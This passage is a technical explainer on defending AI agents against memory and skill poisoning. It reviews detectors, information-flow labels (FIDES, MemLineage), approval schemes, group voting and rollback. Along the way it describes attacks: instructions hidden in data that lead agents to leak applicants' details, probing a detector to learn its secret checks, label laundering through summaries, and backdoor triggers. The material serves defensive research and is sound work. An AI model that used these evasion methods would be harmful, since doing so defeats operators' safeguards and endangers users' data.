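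Useful skills can also attract concentrated attention, because the model should focus on a skill's one essential rule if it has one, such as checking every delivery address against the order. To run RouteGuard, an operator also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies usually don't provide for closed models. The operator could run it on an open model instead, but that model might respond to the skill differently from the agent's model.

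### Secret and randomised checks

An operator can also keep part of the detector secret. In 2006, Wang, Parekh and Stolfo proposed this for network traffic in *Anagram*. Their detector learns which short runs of bytes occur in normal packets, then scores each new packet by the share of its runs that are unfamiliar. An attacker could lower this score by adding normal-looking padding, so Anagram can use a secret random pattern to divide each packet into parts and score them separately. An attacker who doesn't know the pattern can't tell where to put the padding.

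Suppose an agent's operator could check ten features of each note but secretly checks only three, and rejects any note that is abnormal on at least one of them. A forged note that is abnormal on two of the ten features would pass with probability

(8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 0.47

If the operator always checks the same three features, the attacker can discover them by submitting harmless notes that are each abnormal on a single feature and seeing which ones the screen rejects. Ten notes are enough to reveal all three. In 2014, Pastrana, Orfila and colleagues showed in *Randomized Anagram Revisited* that an attacker who could query Anagram and observe its decisions could recover its secret pattern.

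The operator could prevent this by choosing three features at random for each note, but the attacker would then get another chance with every new note. If the attacker submitted five forged notes, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one passed and about a 98% chance that the screen rejected at least one. Randomisation therefore helps an operator who responds to one rejection by investigating everything from the same source, but does little for one who only discards the rejected note.

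Customers may be able to learn the screen's decisions without access to it. Someone who has tried to plant a claim about lids can start a new chat, ask about lids, and see whether the agent repeats the claim. An agent that answers the public can't block all such questions, though a delay before it uses new notes would slow the probing.

Random checks can also reject honest but unusual experience. An honest note that is abnormal on two of the ten features has the same 53% chance of rejection as the forged one. If a forged note is normal on all ten, keeping the checks secret or choosing them at random won't expose it.

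| Signal | Main assumption | Test with an attacker who knew the defence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of forgery in the text (SENTINEL) | Forged records keep recognisable wording | Preliminary test; no significant protection | Paraphrased records |
| Rerun without one memory (MemAudit) | Someone notices the harm, and it depends on individual entries | None | Redundant entries; honest entries that contributed to the harm |
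| Predicted result of a rerun (DriftGuard) | New attacks resemble those in the training data | None; tested on three existing attacks | Wording that misleads the prediction model; redundant entries |
| Consensus among memories (A-MemGuard) | Most of the retrieved memories are honest | Failed completely on a medical-records agent | Poisoned majorities; single records; honest changes |
| Attention and other internal activity (RouteGuard) | Effective poison changes the model's activity in a recognisable way | Not among RouteGuard's evaluation questions; similar monitors failed | Disguised activity; honest skills that attract attention |
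| Secret or random features (Anagram) | The attacker can't learn the secret, and the poison is abnormal on some feature | Queries revealed a fixed secret | Repeated attempts; poison that is normal on every feature |

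## What protects an agent when poison cannot be recognised?

An operator can limit what a forged note can do even if the note looks normal on every feature. For example, the shop's software could reject any delivery address that came from a web page, without judging whether the page was trustworthy. A rule like this works on poison that no detector can find, but it also restricts legitimate experience from the same source.

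### Labels that record where data came from

Information-flow control, an old technique in computer security, labels each piece of data by its source, passes the label on to anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before the program acts. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains how this works for agents. A result based on several inputs takes the most restrictive of their labels, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels against written rules. The engine doesn't rely on the model's judgement, so persuasive text can't change its decision.

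Costa, Köpf and colleagues built a system of this kind, FIDES, and tested it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without receiving the text. If the task requires a summary, a separate model without tools summarises the text, and FIDES stores the result in another untrusted variable. The planner can also send that model a yes-or-no question, so a hostile page can pass only one bit of information to the planner.

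An operator can set different rules for different arguments of a tool call. For the shop, one rule could require the delivery address to come from the original order, and another could let the accompanying message draw on a manufacturer's help page.

The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. 21 succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none succeeded with them on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

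| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

No attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent with label rules either, so FIDES's variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under the same kind of restriction. Replacing GPT-4o with o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so some of the unfinished tasks were due to GPT-4o's difficulty in using the variables.

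The perfect security score depended on accurate labels. The team marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but an operator doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

Some of the lost tasks were ones that the rules should block. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker who plants a hidden instruction wants it to do. A shop that wants its agent to learn procedures from manufacturers' websites faces the same conflict. The rules also don't check whether a summary is true, so a hostile email could make the separate model write a misleading one without breaking any rule.

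Microsoft (2026) includes FIDES as an experimental feature in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents.

### When the agent writes the poison itself

A label protects the agent only if it stays with the content. If the agent reads a forged help page and saves a summary, a check of who wrote the summary would accept it, because the agent is an authorised author.

Labels can disappear even within a single task. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that used CaMeL, a design similar to FIDES in which one model plans from the user's request and another reads untrusted data. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted but included a summary of it in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants'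 details to an outsider. On the team's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% when labels also passed between agents. A skill library could lose labels in the same way if the model that writes skills receives labelled trajectories but the agent receives the skill as an unlabelled instruction.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, attach labels to the memory itself. Each entry carries a cryptographic signature, a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a list of its parents, the entries that the agent had in its context when it wrote the new one. Each parent p of an entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, an estimate of its influence. The new entry's level is

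trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

where τ is a threshold. A higher number means less trust, so one sufficiently influential external parent is enough to make the entry external. If every link in a chain of summaries has a weight above τ, the label reaches the last summary, however often the agent has reworded the text. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, MemLineage checks the labels of the entries behind the action's arguments.

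Ouyang and Hou first tested MemLineage against three kinds of scripted attack, and it stopped all of them. Signatures alone stopped poison from an unregistered writer, but not poison that the agent had signed itself, including a summary of an external document. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but the script fixed both the attacks and the agent's responses. With a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack succeeded in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true success rate against MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

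Another test used six pairs of banking tasks and attacks, with an agent set up to trust tool outputs. All six attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with MemLineage. The agent completed only two of the six tasks when MemLineage just blocked the harmful calls, but four when MemLineage replaced the attacker's values with values from a trusted bill. The benchmark supplied those values, whereas a real operator would need a reliable source for them, such as the shop's order database.

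### How labels get lost or spread too far

MemLineage treats an entry as trusted if none of its recorded parents has a weight above τ. An attack can therefore succeed if the software fails to record a parent or underestimates its influence. In one of Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, the estimated weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each rewriting. After five steps it was

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

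which is below a threshold of 0.3, so the label disappeared and the harmful action went through. A stricter mode blocks sensitive actions based on entries without recorded parents. It also blocked one of four harmless test workflows, in which the agent acted on a reminder that the user had saved directly.

The simplest way to avoid underestimating influence is to give every entry in the context a weight of 1, but then the untrusted label spreads quickly. Suppose 10% of the shop's notes come from outside and the agent reads five random notes whenever it writes a new one. Only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the new notes would have no untrusted parent. If the agent then wrote another set from these new notes in the same way, only 0.59⁵, or about 7%, would still be trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies the related difficulty of deciding which parts of a model's context to label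 separately when the model may combine information from several sources.

Checking the source of each argument in an action blocks fewer legitimate actions than checking the whole context. Ouyang and Hou scripted 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together. A rule that blocked every sensitive action with untrusted text in the context stopped all 13. Checking each argument's source blocked all the attacker's values and still allowed nine of the 13 actions, though some needed a repair first.

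In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) measured how keeping labels from one request to the next affects task completion and attack success. Their planner receives a description of each stored result but never its content. Enforcing the labels cut task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, mostly because many tasks needed outside data for actions that required trusted data. The attack success rate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, since the planner was already hard to attack without the label checks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their test only weakly exercises delayed memory poisoning, so it gives a much better estimate of the loss in task completion than of the security benefit.

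Fine-tuning also breaks the link between content and its label. If a model has trained on the forged help page, the page can influence its answers without appearing in its context, so MemLineage would have no parent to record. Ouyang and Hou assume the model's weights are trustworthy. An operator could label everything the model produces as untrusted, but that would block nearly all sensitive actions.

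### Approving untrusted data

If an agent could never act on outside information, much of its experience would be useless. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent use untrusted memory once a person or another model has approved the exact text for a particular tool. Until then, the agent sees that memory only as placeholders. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that every argument reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved for that tool.

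The guarantee means that information was authorised, not that it is true, and it doesn't limit what the agent later uses that information for. If someone approves a customer's address for one parcel, the agent could later send a different customer's parcel there without asking again.

On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark for delayed memory attacks, no attack on PerMIT succeeded with any of four agent models when a language model decided what to approve. But even when the system approved every request, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time, so the benchmark was not a demanding test of the approvals. The agents' average score across seven kinds of ordinary task was 89–97% with automatic approval, 83–93% when the agent's own model decided, and 71–87% with two smaller models. Jiang and colleagues leave open how well these models would resist an attacker who repeatedly adjusted the poison to win their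 approval.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* warns that asking people to approve every consequential action scales poorly and makes them less vigilant. Labels can reduce the number of approval requests and show the reviewer where a value came from.

PerMIT can also share approvals between users. An entry becomes available to everyone after N people have approved it, and a rejection sends it to a panel. If an attacker controls f of the approving accounts and each honest reviewer independently recognises the poison with probability q, the chance that nobody rejects it is at most

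(1 − q)^(N − f)

With ten approvals, four of them from the attacker, the chance that every honest reviewer misses the poison is about 1.6% if each has a 50% chance of recognising it. If each has only a 5% chance, it rises to 74%. Jiang and colleagues also found in simulations that the risk increases when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. A larger quorum therefore gives little protection against in-distribution poison if the reviewers see only its ordinary-looking text.

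### Separate groups and a vote

An operator can limit an attacker's influence without recognising the poison. Suppose the shop assigns its customers to 50 groups and keeps each group's experience separate. When a customer asks for a refund without a receipt, the shop runs the agent 50 times, each time with a different group's experience, and takes a vote.

If the vote is 34 to 16 in favour, an attacker who controls any eight groups can switch at most eight votes. The result would then be 26 to 24, and the decision would stand. Controlling a ninth group could produce a tie. More generally, if the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, corrupting r groups cannot change the result as long as

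a − b > 2r

This calculation is a certificate, a proof that holds for any poison in those groups, even if the attacker knows the whole system. A vote can also limit the influence of individual retrieved notes. If the agent considers ten notes separately and the vote is 7 to 3, replacing one honest note with a poisoned one cannot change the result, but replacing two could cause a tie.

The guarantee depends on how many groups are corrupted, not on how many attackers there are. If the shop assigned each conversation to a random group, one customer could reach nine groups with nine conversations. Keeping all of a customer's conversations in the same group prevents this, but an attacker can still open nine accounts. Shared material is a bigger problem, because one source can affect every vote if all 50 agents read the same forged help page or use a skill distilled from everyone's conversations.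 A-MemGuard's consensus check had a similar weakness, because it didn't limit how many of the retrieved memories could come from one source.

Separating the groups also slows learning. Suppose the store contains 100 cases of a new problem and an agent needs five to learn the right response. With 50 groups, each would have two cases on average and only about 5% would have five or more, so the right response would lose the vote even though the store has 20 times as many cases as one agent needs. With ten groups, about 98% would have enough cases, but even a unanimous vote would withstand only four corrupted groups, compared with 24 for a unanimous vote of 50.

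The method also needs answers that software can count, such as "refund" or "no refund", and up to 50 times as much computing per decision. To protect fine-tuning in the same way, the operator would have to train a separate model for each group. The certificate doesn't show whether the original decision was right. After a real recall, honest complaints could reach all 50 groups and lead most of them to the same overly broad refund rule.

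### Trying out a skill before adopting it

The refund rule is easier to catch by testing it on cases unlike those that produced it. The rule is wrong for 98% of lid complaints, so a few ordinary ones would almost certainly expose it. In Noor and Jiang's experiment, testing new security policies on legitimate requests prevented many wrongful refusals, which is some direct evidence for this approach.

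A backdoor is much harder to find this way. If its trigger appears in one in 1,000 test cases, 500 random tests have only a 39% chance of including it, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 tests. If the attacker has chosen a trigger phrase that ordinary customers never use, testing ordinary cases will not reveal the backdoor, however many are run.

An operator could also quarantine new experience for a few days, in case other evidence shows that its source was dishonest. But the agent doesn't use a note while it is quarantined, so waiting reveals nothing about the note's effects, such as a missing parcel. The operator could learn more by having the agent plan each task with and without the new note, then comparing the plans before the agent carries either out.

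Chen and colleagues recommend introducing skills gradually and keeping earlier versions, but they did not measure the effect of either step. They also suggest evaluating agents without the candidate skill, so that behaviour caused by the skill doesn't count as new evidence for it. If only 5% of the shop's sessions used a new rule at first, a broadly harmful rule would affect fewer customers before someone noticed, but an attacker with a secret trigger could wait for the full release before using it.

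### Undoing the damage

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agent memory have version histories, expiry dates and rollback, as databases do. Records of where each entry came from make rollback more precise. If the shop discovers that a help page was forged, it can find the notes written from that page, the skills distilled from those notes, and any later notes by agents that used those skills. It can then remove them and rebuild the skills from the remaining records.

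Deleting only the original page would not be enough, because skills and later memories may already contain copies of the poison. Rollback based on MemLineage's records would have the same weaknesses as its labels. Records that omit parents would leave poison behind, while records that count everything in the context as a parent could cause most of the store to be deleted. Ouyang and Hou tested repairs to individual tool calls but did not test cleaning up a poisoned memory.

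Removing poison also becomes harder once an agent has passed memories to other agents. If the agent has trained on the poison, the operator needs a copy of the model from before that training and must repeat any useful training without the affected records. Rollback can't recover a parcel that has already gone to the attacker.

### Poison that gets past each measure

| Poison | Source labels | Vote between groups | Tests before adoption |
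|---|---|---|---|
| Forged shipping rule from a web page | Blocked at shipment if the label survives | Outvoted if the page reaches few enough groups | Caught if the tests compare addresses with orders |
| False product information | Can still appear in ordinary answers | Outvoted under the same condition | Caught only if the tester knows the right answer |
| Genuine recall cases that lead to an overly broad rule | Not blocked if the shop trusts the cases | Not stopped if most groups have similar cases | Caught by testing on ordinary complaints |
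| Backdoor with a secret trigger | Sensitive actions blocked unless training has removed the label | Outvoted if it affects few enough groups | Missed unless the tests include the trigger |
| Hidden preference in training data | Label lost in training | Outvoted if few enough of the separately trained models have it | Missed unless the tests look for that preference |

Source labels also fail when an attacker controls a source that the operator trusts. For example, the software in Microsoft's work with GitHub labels files from private code repositories as trusted and files from public ones as untrusted. A dishonest contractor with access to a private repository could plant poison that starts with a trusted label. Requiring a second source for sensitive values would help only if the contractor couldn't edit that source too.
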